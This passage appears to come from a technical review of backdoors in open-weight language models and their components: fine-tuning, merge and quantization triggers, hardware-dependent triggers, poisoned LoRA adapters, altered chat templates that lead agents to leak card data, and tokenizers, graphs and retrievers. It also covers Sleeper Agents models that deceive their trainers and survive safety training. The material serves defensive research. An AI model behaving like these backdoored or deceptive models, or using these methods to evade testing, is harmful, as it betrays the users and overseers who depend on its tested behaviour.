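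Further training can weaken an ordinary backdoor. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built models in which it has the opposite effect, so that a user's harmless fine-tuning switches the bad behaviour on. Write ft(θ) for the weights that result when a user fine-tunes θ. The attacker wants θ to behave well and ft(θ) to behave badly, and so trains θ to stay close to a clean model while also reducing

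L_bad(ft(θ))

where L_bad is low when the model misbehaves.

The attacker doesn't know what data the user will choose, so Gloaguen and colleagues simulated the user's fine-tuning. At every training step they made a copy of the model, fine-tuned it briefly on general instructions, measured L_bad on the copy and adjusted the original to lower it. Calculating this adjustment exactly would require tracing how each weight of the original affects the whole simulated training run, so they used a common shortcut, which assumes that a small change to the original produces the same change in the copy. They also measured L_bad on a version of the model with random noise added to its weights, which made the attack work under a wider range of training conditions.

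In the most successful test, the hidden behaviour was answering harmful requests. The table gives the share of such requests that two Llama models answered before and after fine-tuning on four public datasets:

| User's training data | 1B, ordinary | 1B, tampered | 3B, ordinary | 3B, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 14.2% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 10.6% | 51.5% | 11.0% | 55.5% |
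| Code | 32.6% | 82.8% | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Maths | 19.8% | 93.0% | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 8.8% | 73.6% | 22.5% | 92.1% |

The ordinary models matter here because harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals anyway. On code, it accounts for a good part of the effect.

The advertising backdoor was less reliable. A tampered Phi-2 mentioned the brand in 65% of its answers after fine-tuning on maths, but in under 1% after fine-tuning on general instructions, probably because the latter trains the model to give ordinary answers to ordinary questions.

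Gloaguen and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that the attack is robust to the user's choices. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama and medical questions, the brand appeared in 44% of answers under their standard settings. This fell to 9% when the user trained a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights, and to below 5% at each of the three other learning rates they tried. But the standard settings are close to the defaults of a popular training library, so many users would choose something similar. An attacker who publishes a model also needs only some of its users to activate the backdoor. Simulating users takes a lot of compute, which limited the experiments to models of at most 3 billion parameters.

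The behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so a developer who repeats the safety tests after fine-tuning has a good chance of seeing it, but one who checks only whether the model has improved at maths probably won't. Gloaguen and colleagues also made a version in which fine-tuning activates a backdoor that still needs a keyword in the prompt. Repeating the usual tests would be much less likely to expose this backdoor.

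### Merging, and models prepared for several changes

People merge models to combine their skills without any training. Take a base model θ₀ and two fine-tuned versions of it, θ₀ + Δ₁ and θ₀ + Δ₂. The simplest merge is a weighted average:

θ₀ + αΔ₁ + (1 − α)Δ₂

If the first contributor planted a backdoor, it is part of Δ₁, and the merged model contains it at reduced strength. The weakened backdoor can still work. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites work in which malicious adapters kept their backdoors after being merged with harmless ones.

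A contributor can also offer a model that is harmless until it is merged with another. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained a model to behave well when its own weight changes, Δ₁, were at full strength and badly when they were scaled down. They used random noise in place of the other model's unknown weight changes, Δ₂. The scaling factor on Δ₁, α, is 1 in the published model and smaller in any merge, so merging switches the bad behaviour on.

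They prepared the same model for quantization and pruning too. (Pruning removes weights or whole layers to make a model smaller.) The training objective is

L_good(θ) + Σ λ_T L_bad(θ + δ_T)

where the sum runs over the changes T that a user might make, δ_T is a cheap imitation of what T does to the weights, and λ_T sets how much T counts. For quantization the imitation is random noise, and for pruning it is the removal of small weights or random layers.

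They then applied 13 real transformations to four models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, with three different payloads. In 137 of the 156 combinations, the payload appeared at least 20% of the time. The table shows some results for two of the payloads. One makes the model stop refusing harmful requests, and the other makes it answer in Chinese when the prompt contains a trigger.

| Change to the published model | No refusal, Llama 8B | No refusal, Qwen 4B | Triggered payload, Llama 8B | Triggered payload, Qwen 4B |
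|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| 4-bit quantization (NF4) | 76% | 71% | 95% | 73% |
| 4-bit quantization (GGUF) | 11% | 45% | 78% | 38% |
| Pruning the smallest 20% of weights | 95% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Merging by weighted average | 98% | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| Merging by the TIES method | 97% | 49% | 97% | 95% |

The second payload is more worrying for agents because it depends on two conditions, so even a tester who knew the trigger would see almost nothing in the published model.

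The attack can work even when the attacker's model is a small part of the merge. When a tampered Llama with the brand-name payload made up a fifth of the weighted average, the brand appeared in every answer. At four-fifths, it appeared in 61% of answers, presumably because the merge was then closer to the published model. The attack also worked at least 90% of the time with each of four other public models as partners. With the TIES method, however, the brand appeared in 46% of Llama's answers and 1% of Qwen's. All these merges combined two models, so it is unclear how well the attack would work in a merge of five or ten.

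These results complicate the noise defence. Noise helped against the 2024 attack, but a model trained to misbehave under noise would probably misbehave when a defender adds some. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore propose that users add noise to a downloaded model, or quantize it, before running safety tests, which may bring out hidden behaviour without the expense of fine-tuning first. This makes noise more useful as part of a test than as a fix applied without checking the result.

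### The same file on different chips

Two machines can compute slightly different results from identical weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects the total, and different chips add in different orders. In an example from *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026), 10,000 equal terms should add up to exactly 1, but an Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

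Such differences are normally harmless. Möller and colleagues adjusted image classifiers so that one chosen image lay almost exactly on the boundary between two labels, where rounding error decided its label. This worked in at least 94% of attempts for nearly every pair of five Nvidia setups. The attack only affected images picked in advance, however, and failed with more than about four of them. A single step of training on clean data removed at least 94% of the backdoors.

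*FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) produces the effect in language models regardless of the input. One set of weight changes amplifies the tiny difference between chips into a clear internal signal, and a second set makes the output depend on that signal. On identical programming tasks, a tampered Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote vulnerable code 49.0% of the time on an A100 and 15.7% of the time on an H200. Before the second set of changes, the rate was 11.8%.

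They tested defences on a simpler version, whose payload was an invisible marker identifying the chip. Either running the model at 32 bits or pruning a tenth of its weights cut the rate at which both chips produced the right marker from 100% to below 1%, with little change in benchmark scores. But running at 32 bits is slower, and an attacker who anticipated these defences might get around them. The attack may also be less reliable in practice than in the experiment, where the model handled one request at a time. A busy server processes requests in batches, which can change the order of additions. In Möller and colleagues' experiments, batching disabled some backdoors and left others intact.

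*Weight2Shell* (November 2026), by the security company CertiK, is the demonstration closest to a real agent. It uses a difference between systems that is larger and more predictable than differences in rounding. In the bfloat16 format, numbers closer to zero than 2⁻¹²⁶ are called subnormal, and some systems replace them with zero. When CertiK doubled 4,096 numbers equal to plus or minus 2⁻¹³⁰, an Apple M5 Max returned zero every time and an A100 always returned the correct value.

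CertiK exploited this by training what The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes as an environment gate. The gate's value multiplies the rest of the neuron's output, as in the neurons that Lazarus edits. If the value is subnormal, the neuron stays active on the A100 but contributes nothing on the Mac. CertiK first taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to request a tool call, then trained the gate to suppress the request. Because the neuron is active only on the A100, the model looks harmless there but requests the tool call on the Mac.

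CertiK connected OpenAI's Codex to each machine and typed the same greeting. With the model on the Mac, Codex ran a command that opened the Calculator app. With the model on the A100, it replied politely. The weight files had identical hashes, and the model's code did not check which device it was running on. According to Antipov (2026), in *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа*, the difference persisted when CertiK switched to two other programs for running models, MLX-LM and vLLM.

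A second experiment went in the opposite direction. The original 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 refused 20 harmful requests on both machines. The altered version still refused them on the Mac, but none of its 20 answers on the A100 contained typical refusal phrases. On 18 further requests, CertiK found signs of refusal in 17 answers on the Mac and none on the A100. Antipov notes that the check looked only for such phrases, so an answer without them may still have been useless to the requester.

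In these controlled demonstrations, CertiK chose both machines and the greeting, used a harmless payload, and had already allowed Codex to run commands. Testing one greeting was enough to show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work in long sessions or on other Macs and GPUs. If a tester could make the A100 replace subnormal numbers with zero, the gate should fail there too, and the tool call should appear during the test and expose the backdoor.

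### What a test covers, and what it costs

An evaluation covers only the precision, software and hardware it was run on. Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. Three precisions, two programs for running the model and four types of chip make 24 combinations, and even one named precision can cover several cases. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues quantized their brand-inserting Llama model to 4 bits with GPTQ, which uses sample text to choose the rounded values. The brand appeared in 16% of answers with one sample text and 95% with another.

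How much work testing takes depends on who does it. A company that runs its agent in one configuration needs to test only that configuration, after all quantization, merging and fine-tuning, which takes little more work than testing the downloaded model. Egashira and colleagues want model hubs to check quantized versions as well. This is feasible for the few most popular formats, but no hub can test every model that a user might merge in or every dataset they might train on. Testing is hardest for a vendor whose customers run the agent on their own machines. The vendor can support a short list of configurations and test those, or accept that some customers will run an untested one.

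CertiK recommends limiting what the agent may do and testing again after any change of hardware, driver or inference software. Running a full set of safety tests after every driver update would be excessive for most teams, but they can replay a fixed set of tasks on the old and new configurations and compare the tool calls. Small differences in the wording of answers are expected even without a backdoor, but a new command or an unfamiliar address is worth investigating.

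Testing the final configuration works best when the bad behaviour no longer needs a trigger. After each of the 13 transformations, the Llama model with the Chinese-answer backdoor produced its payload on at most 2% of prompts that lacked the trigger. Testing that model in the form planned for deployment would therefore probably miss the backdoor, unless a scanner could find it without knowing the trigger.

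## Adapters, chat templates and other parts shipped with a model

An agent can be compromised through the other parts it uses even if its base weights are clean. A model normally comes with a tokenizer, which converts text into numbered tokens, and a chat template, which turns a conversation into a single piece of text. The developer may then add an adapter, an image encoder or a separate model for searching documents. These parts often come from different people, and testing only the base model doesn't cover them.

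| Part | What it does | What a reviewer finds inside |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter | Changes the base model's behaviour for some task | Numbers |
| Chat template | Builds the text that the model receives | A short program |
| Tokenizer | Converts text to token numbers and back | Mostly a readable list |
| Lookup memory | Supplies stored vectors for recent phrases | Numbers |
| Computational graph | Specifies the operations that use the weights | Readable operations, but a great many of them |
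| Embedding model | Turns text into vectors for searching | Numbers |
| Image encoder | Turns an image into vectors for the language model | Numbers |

### Why adapters suit an attacker

Hepburn's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) describes a hypothetical researcher at a pharmaceutical company who sets up an assistant on a well-regarded open-weight model. Others have evaluated this base model and understand its behaviour. The researcher adds a LoRA adapter that teaches it the vocabulary of drug discovery and the team's workflows. The assistant is useful, and nobody examines the adapter file.

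Adapters take little compute to train and are quick to download, so hobbyists publish many of them and users try several before choosing one. Their small size doesn't limit the harm they can do, because an adapter can change what the model outputs at every step.

The training data is often missing too. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, surveyed public adapters and found that for about 89%, the creators had either not released the training data or trained directly on public datasets. Because the figure combines these two cases, it doesn't show how many adapters have data that a user could inspect. Without the data, a user can't look for poisoned examples or retrain the adapter and compare the results.

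People can also combine adapters freely. Two adapters made for the same base model simply add up:

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

If a user combines two adapters and the second has a backdoor, the combination contains the whole backdoor unless the user scales that adapter down. An attacker can add a backdoor to someone else's popular adapter in the same way and publish the result as an improved version.

### Poisoning someone else's adapter

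Chen and colleagues developed an attack of this kind that needs only the published adapter and its documentation. In a LoRA adapter, the matrix A turns a layer's input x into a short list of numbers, Ax, which the matrix B turns into a change in the layer's output. Chen and colleagues call the numbers in Ax inline neurons.

The attacker first needs examples of the adapter's task. A strong language model writes prompts based on the documentation, and the adapter answers them. The attacker then varies the prompts and keeps those that raise the coverage:

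coverage = (inline neurons that were among the most active in their layer for at least one prompt) / (all inline neurons)

The idea comes from fuzzing, in which software testers vary a program's inputs to reach code that earlier inputs missed. When coverage stops rising, the attacker adds the trigger and payload to some of the examples and trains a new adapter on them. This adapter has a strong backdoor, but it does its normal task poorly and often misfires.

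In the second stage, the attacker merges the poisoned adapter with the original. Chen and colleagues estimate how much each inline neuron contributes to the normal task. The merged adapter mostly keeps the original version of the important neurons and takes the poisoned version of the others. The attacker can later change the balance without retraining, accepting more false triggers for a higher attack success rate.

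They tested this on six public adapters, including a chatbot, a medical question-answering model and one that writes database queries. The attack succeeded about as often as earlier methods. On the first four adapters, it cut the false-trigger rate by 50% to 70% compared with those methods. For example, a rate of 10% would fall to between 3% and 5%, which is still high for an agent. The adapters produced text, and the study did not measure how the method works for tool calls inside an agent.

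Chen and colleagues also argue that weight-editing methods such as BadEdit can't be used on adapters, because adapters don't contain the feed-forward layers that these methods edit. This seems too strong, because developers can attach LoRA adapters to feed-forward layers, and a ROME edit adds a column times a row to a weight matrix, just as a rank-1 LoRA adapter does.

### Checking an adapter's weights

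An adapter is easier to examine than a complete model because it contains only the change to the base model's weights. A reviewer can compute this change, BA, for each layer and compare its structure with that of many other adapters for the same base. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) does this without running the model. Its detector measures the shape of the changes to the attention layers, including how their strength is distributed across directions. On held-out adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, it separated every poisoned adapter from every benign one.

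That is encouraging for known attacks, but the paper leaves for future work the question of attackers who adapt to the detector. Chen and colleagues report that their merged adapters were substantially harder for existing defences to detect. Even a small error rate would matter on a large hub. If one adapter in 1,000 is poisoned and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, it will flag about ten clean adapters for each poisoned one on the hub.

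Security companies have begun to build such checks for their customers. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. If the publisher has added the adapter to the base weights, a reviewer who has the original base weights can subtract them to recover the change, since (W + BA) − W = BA. This doesn't work if the publisher hides which base model they used, and the result is only approximate if they quantized the merged weights.

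### How a chat template becomes a backdoor

A chat template turns a conversation into the single text that a chat model receives, with special markers showing where the system instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies begin. Most templates are small programs written in Jinja2, with conditions and loops, and they run every time the harness calls the model. A GGUF file contains the template along with the weights. The original developers usually publish only full-precision weights, so many users rely on volunteers to convert the model to GGUF, and these volunteers can change the template.

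Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, reported this attack for the security company Pillar Security. Let T(m) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation m, δ the trigger, and p the attacker's instruction. The altered template T′ works as follows:

- if the latest user message contains δ, T′(m) is p followed by T(m);
- otherwise, T′(m) = T(m).

The instruction p goes ahead of the developer's instructions in the system prompt, which models are trained to give the most authority. The user never sees p in the chat window.

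Without the trigger, the model gets the same text as before and processes it with the original weights, so benchmarks show no loss of quality. Training Kerkoporta's backdoor into a model, by contrast, lowered its score by several points. With the trigger, the template always inserts the instruction, so the attack success rate depends on how often the model follows it.

The 2025 report was a proof of concept on a single model, as Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* explains, so Fogel joined researchers at Fujitsu to test whether the attack worked more generally. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, reports the results. The team altered the templates of eighteen models from seven families. One hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. On 500 factual questions per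 model, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present. An extended version, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), gives the results by family. Accuracy with the trigger present ranged from 4% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS to 25% for the Qwen models.

Another instruction told the models to include a link chosen by the attacker. They did so in 90% of triggered answers when the link was visible and 81% when it was in a hidden comment, but only 67% when they had to encode it first. No link appeared without the trigger. The researchers repeated the tests on three of the models, using four different programs to run them, and success rates differed by less than 5% on average.

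*BadTemplate* (2026) uses the template to put a backdoor instruction into the system prompt and relies on the model to apply it. In Fogel and colleagues' version, the template itself checks for the trigger, so ordinary prompts don't contain the instruction. A developer who logs a few ordinary prompts as the model receives them would therefore be more likely to notice BadTemplate's instruction.

### Template attacks on agents

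Fogel and colleagues also ran 3,868 agent episodes on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. A quarter of these episodes combined the altered template with the trigger. In AgentDojo, where agents handle tasks such as banking and travel, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 61% of the combined episodes with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. In episodes that lacked the altered template, the trigger or both, the rate never exceeded 0.8%.

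The researchers attribute Qwen's lower figure to the way it reasons before acting and say it is not a safety property. In most failed attacks, Qwen either focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. A larger token limit might remove the second cause, but the first looks like a degree of resistance, intended or not. Whenever the attack succeeded, Qwen's written reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction and gave it priority, so anyone monitoring that reasoning could have noticed the attack, much as with Kerkoporta.

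On Agent Security Bench, the hidden instruction told the agent to prefer a malicious tool. Mistral-8B chose that tool in 83% of triggered episodes. GPT-OSS-20B chose it in 33.5%, but it also did so 17.2% of the time with a clean template, so the backdoor added about 16 percentage points.

Fogel and colleagues say that the attack bypasses all the prompt-injection defences they tested. Two of the benchmark's defences barely lowered the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B, leaving it at 79% and 82%. A third cut the rate to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. The weak results make sense because these defences target instructions in tool results and other outside text, while the template's instruction arrives in the system prompt. A rule in the harness that blocks calls to unknown addresses would work wherever the instruction came from.

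Two demonstrations used complete agents that other people had built. In the first, a web-browsing agent running on Qwen3-14B bought two items from a mock shop. The trigger was ordinary wording on the checkout form, so neither the user nor the attacker had to add anything. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase normally. In the second, a coding agent built a web application, and a common request from the developer made it add a link to the attacker's script. When someone opened the finished application, the script stole their login data. There were too few runs to establish a precise success rate, but the first demonstration shows that a template can use a natural trigger without any of the training that Mada's Linux backdoor required.

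### Reading the template

Fogel and colleagues' attack adds fewer than ten lines to the chat template. A developer can extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it line by line with the one published by the model's original developer. A condition that inserts an instruction when the user's message contains a certain phrase has no obvious purpose in code for formatting messages. A developer who isn't sure about a difference can use the original template.

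Weights can't be checked by reading them, because nobody can work out from them what a model will do. Comparing two sets of weights doesn't help much either, because legitimate fine-tuning or quantization can change nearly all of them. A hash can show that two weight files are identical, but if they differ, it can't show whether the difference is harmful.

Fogel and colleagues think comparing templates would produce too many false alarms at scale, because organizations often customize them for good reasons. That is a problem for an automatic scanner on a hub, but much less so for a developer who has only one template to read. Hubs may also be able to have people read the templates. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files, but they contained only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 520 hours, and after that would only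 need to read new ones.

Attackers can disguise the added logic from scanners that look for typical patterns, but comparing the file with the original would still reveal the change. A bigger problem is that few people check for such changes. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and its security scans flagged none of them. The researchers reported this to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a popular program for running models, but neither had committed to a fix by the time the paper was published.

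Real attackers now alter chat templates. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models from two actors, both of whom had used this method. One actor uploaded models first and added the malicious instructions later, so developers should check the exact version they deploy and check again after every update.

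### Tokenizers and computational graphs

The tokenizer contains a table that assigns a number to each token. If someone swaps the numbers for "allow" and "deny", a developer's instruction to deny a request reaches the model with the number that stood for "allow" in training. The weights are unchanged, and the logged text still looks correct. In *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* (2024), Nvidia's AI Red Team warned that an attacker who can edit the tokenizer's file can create this kind of mismatch between the user's text and the model's input.

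A crude swap would affect every use of the two words, so it is less selective than a good backdoor. A developer can also detect it easily by comparing the file with the original, or by running the same sample text through both tokenizers and checking that the numbers match.

Some file formats also store the model's computational graph, the sequence of operations that the computer performs with the weights. An attacker can add operations to it. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) added a check for a trigger phrase and a vector that weakens the model's refusals when the phrase is present. The altered models then complied with more than 60% of harmful requests. The vector serves much the same purpose as the direction used in SteerEdit, but the graph can apply it as an extra step, so the attacker doesn't have to build it into the weights. A reviewer can compare the graph with a trusted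 export of the same model, but some differences may be harmless because conversion software can also rearrange operations.

### Lookup memory

Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a language model a large table of learned vectors and looks up entries based on the most recent tokens. A separate entry for every possible phrase would need too much space. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, there are already 10 billion pairs. Engram therefore uses hash functions, which turn a phrase into a row number in a smaller table, as shreyansh26 (2026) explains in *Paper Summary #17*. For a phrase g made up of the last n tokens, hash function k selects the row

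z = φₙ,ₖ(g)

and the model reads the vector stored there, Eₙ,ₖ[z]. It does this for phrases of several lengths, with several hash functions for each, and joins the vectors together. Two phrases may share one row by chance, but they are unlikely to share all of them.

In October 2026, Pillar Security published *BadEngram*, an attack on this kind of memory, and called the memory a new attack surface in open-weight models. Engram's table would interest an attacker because its row numbers depend only on the last few tokens. A phrase therefore maps to the same rows wherever it appears, unlike the keys in BadEdit, which had to be collected from many sentences. If the phrase is rare, the model seldom looks up all of those rows together when processing ordinary text. The model also weights the retrieved vector according to the surrounding context, which gives some protection.

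The fixed row numbers could also help defenders. Anyone with the original table can list which rows have changed and then test phrases that lead to them. Without the original, defenders have to look for tampering in a very large table of numbers, which is as hard to interpret as other model weights.

### Retrieval models and image encoders

Many agents search a collection of documents before they answer. An embedding model E turns the query q and each document d into vectors, and the agent receives the documents with the highest similarity, for example

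s(q, d) = E(q) · E(d)

Someone who tampers with an agent's embedding model can make it place queries on a chosen topic close to the attacker's document. The agent then retrieves that document and reads any instructions in it. The language model, its chat template and every other document may be unaltered.

In *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation of Large Language Models* (2024), Clop and Teglia poisoned the data used to fine-tune a retrieval model so that it would return the attacker's documents for chosen queries. This worked more often than only adding malicious documents to the collection, but the attacker has to influence the retrieval model as well as get a document into the collection. The language model must then follow the instructions in that document, so defences against prompt injection that fail against a tampered chat template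 may help here.

Image encoders carry a similar risk for agents that work from screenshots or scanned documents. Developers of vision-language models often reuse an existing encoder, so one compromised encoder can affect many models. In *BadEncoder* (2021), Jia, Liu and Gong altered image encoders so that any picture with the trigger produced nearly the same vector as a picture of the attacker's choice. Classifiers that other people trained on the encoder inherited the backdoor, putting nearly all triggered images in the attacker's class while remaining about as accurate on clean ones. The experiments used classifiers, so they don't show how reliably such an encoder would make an agent click a particular button. Dabholkar and colleagues' direct edits to vision-language models are more direct evidence, since some made a complete model give the attacker's chosen answer.

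### Files that run code when someone loads them

If loading a model file runs code, an attacker may not need to influence the model itself. PyTorch's traditional checkpoint format uses pickle, Python's method for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, which can include calls to other functions. Loading an untrusted pickle file is therefore similar to running an untrusted program. Any malicious code runs before the agent receives its first prompt, with the same access as the program that loads the file.

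The safetensors format removes this danger from the weight file. A safetensors file contains a short description of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers, and has no way to store a function call. Düzgün notes that the loader also rejects a file if the declared blocks don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a hidden program. GGUF loaders, by contrast, ignore extra bytes at the end of a file. One of the attackers Düzgün found had hidden malware in those bytes and altered the chat template so that the model's replies would include a request for the user to run a command that unpacked it.

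Safetensors doesn't protect the rest of the download. The chat template is in a separate file, and some repositories include Python code for unusual model designs, which the loading software runs if the user allows it. In 2024, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, let a malicious template run code on the user's machine. The developers fixed it by restricting what templates can do, but Fogel and colleagues' attack still works because it uses only permitted operations. In September 2026, Pillar Security reported that even inspecting a model in Unsloth Studio could lead to arbitrary code execution.

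A developer can reduce these risks by choosing safetensors where possible, refusing to run bundled code, and taking the template and tokenizer from the model's original publisher. Signatures that cover the complete package would make it easier to notice when someone has replaced a part. None of these measures would reveal a backdoor that the original publisher put in the weights or an adapter.

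## Whether further training removes a backdoor

A developer who downloads a backdoored model usually trains it further before deploying it. The developer's data doesn't contain the trigger, so this training never directly corrects the response to it, but it may weaken the backdoor by changing the weights that produce the response. Some experiments found that the backdoor almost disappears, and others that it works as well as before.

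### Safety training and *Sleeper Agents*

Hubinger and colleagues studied this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Besides the models that wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave a certain year, they trained models to answer with a hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model had been deployed. They then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers; and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and then train the model to behave well on them.

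The backdoors often survived further training, and they lasted longest in the largest models. They also lasted longer in models that had learned, before answering, to reason about how to deceive the people training them. This was still true of models trained to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning. Zhan and colleagues point out that one model even wrote slightly more vulnerable code after reinforcement learning, which could be noise or a sign that it had become better at coding.

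Adversarial training can make a backdoor harder to discover by accident. Without using the real trigger, the testers found other prompts that produced the hostile sentence. After training, the model behaved well on those prompts but still produced the hostile sentence in response to the real trigger. The training had mostly taught it to distinguish the trigger from similar inputs.

These experiments tested single answers, and the safety training taught good behavior in general. Agent developers train models on long records of tool use, which may affect a backdoor differently.

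### Clean training for agents

The first results for agents also suggested that backdoors survive further training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the backdoors in BadAgent generally kept an attack success rate above 90% after fine-tuning on clean data.

Boisvert and colleagues tested the same thing with more demanding tasks. They heavily poisoned models, at a rate of 50% of the clean set for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena, then fine-tuned them on clean data as an unsuspecting developer would. For τ-Bench they used 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 examples, of which only 70 were airline customer-service sessions like those in the test and the rest were general examples of tool use. For WebArena they used a clean version of the dataset they had originally poisoned. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena, while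 the agents at first improved at their legitimate tasks.

Zhan and colleagues got a very different result with software-engineering agents. Their developer fine-tuned the backdoored model on 5,000 sessions in which an agent had solved a coding problem. Reinforcement learning followed on 1,600 other coding tasks, with full reward for solving the problem and partial reward for a change that resembled the correct one. The attacker had no access to any of this data. With the trigger at a random place in the session, the payload appeared in these shares of 100 tests:

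| Model | As released | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. Boisvert and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning had little effect on a backdoor. Three rounds on clean retail tasks raised a poisoned agent's task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, but lowered the attack success rate only from 99.7% to 99.6%. This matches the attacker's own reinforcement learning in Kerkoporta, where Syros and colleagues also used tasks that never triggered the payload and so never penalised it.

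The amount that training changes the weights may also matter. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the reinforcement learning stage used a hundredth of the learning rate and a twentieth of the steps of the fine-tuning stage, so it probably changed the weights much less. Reinforcement learning with a higher learning rate or more steps might weaken a backdoor further.

Reinforcement learning sometimes seemed to strengthen the backdoor. The backdoor's success rate in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% when the trigger came at the first possible point in the session, but a difference of six in 100 tests could be chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, the 7B model's rate rose from 51% to 70%, which is less likely to be chance. Zhan and colleagues don't know the cause or whether the increase would recur in another run.

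Backdoors can also survive from further back, since Hu and colleagues planted theirs in pretraining and still found them after every later stage.

### What one step of clean training does

Zhan and colleagues explain the erosion with an approximation that Kurita and colleagues had used for text classifiers. Let L_backdoor be the loss that measures how unlikely the model is to produce the payload when it sees the trigger, and L_clean the loss on the developer's data. One training step of size η changes the backdoor's loss by about

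−η⟨∇L_backdoor, ∇L_clean⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. A step on the developer's data weakens the backdoor if the inner product is negative and strengthens it if the inner product is positive.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and the gradient of the backdoor's loss is (2, 1). If the clean gradient is (−1, 1), the dot product is −2 + 1 = −1, so a clean training step with learning rate η raises the backdoor's loss by η. If the clean gradient is (1, 1), the dot product is 3 and the backdoor's loss falls by 3η.

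Zhan and colleagues call the size of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient the gradient compatibility:

C = ⟨∇L_backdoor, ∇L_clean⟩ / ‖∇L_backdoor‖

It was negative in all three released models (−0.121 for 3B, −0.079 for 7B and −0.135 for 30B), which fits the erosion that followed. The 7B model, whose value was closest to zero, kept the most of its backdoor.

It also started with the strongest backdoor. Zhan and colleagues define strength as roughly −log L_backdoor, so a lower loss means a higher strength. This measure can distinguish between models that all have a 100% attack success rate, because the loss can keep falling after the rate reaches its maximum. The lower the loss, the more clean training has to raise it before the payload fails. To test this, the researchers made variants of one backdoored model with different strengths and a compatibility close to zero. After the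 same clean fine-tuning, the weakest variants produced the payload in 23% of tests and the strongest in up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally kept more of the backdoor.

The formula is less reliable over a whole training run, because both gradients change as the weights do. For example, in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of the two gradients on a scale from −1 to 1. A backdoor with a similarity of 0.6 stayed at 100% during clean fine-tuning, but one with a similarity of 0.2 fell from 100% to 70%, although a positive value should have meant no erosion. Part of the reason may be that they calculated the gradients for the outputs of the model's last layer, not for its weights.

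An attacker can prepare a backdoor to withstand later training. After fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues' prepared version of the 7B model still had a 74% attack success rate, compared with 20% for the ordinary backdoored version.

### Why the results disagree

The backdoor's success rate after clean training was 100% in one study and 7% in another. No experiment has varied the likely causes of this difference one at a time, but some of them can be narrowed down.

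The strength of the backdoor could well explain the WebArena result. At a 25% poison rate, the WebArena training data contained more than 11,000 poisoned examples, whereas Zhan and colleagues used 2,345. Boisvert and colleagues didn't measure the backdoor's strength, but a model that has seen the payload so many times has probably learned it thoroughly.

This doesn't explain the τ-Bench result, where 50% amounted to only about 2,000 poisoned sessions. The choice of clean data may matter more there. Nearly all of it was general tool use, which gave the model little practice at situations where the backdoor fires. Zhan and colleagues' clean sessions involved the same kind of work as the sessions with the trigger, so the model kept practising what to do instead of sending out credentials. But the WebArena backdoor survived training on very similar examples, so similar data isn't always enough.

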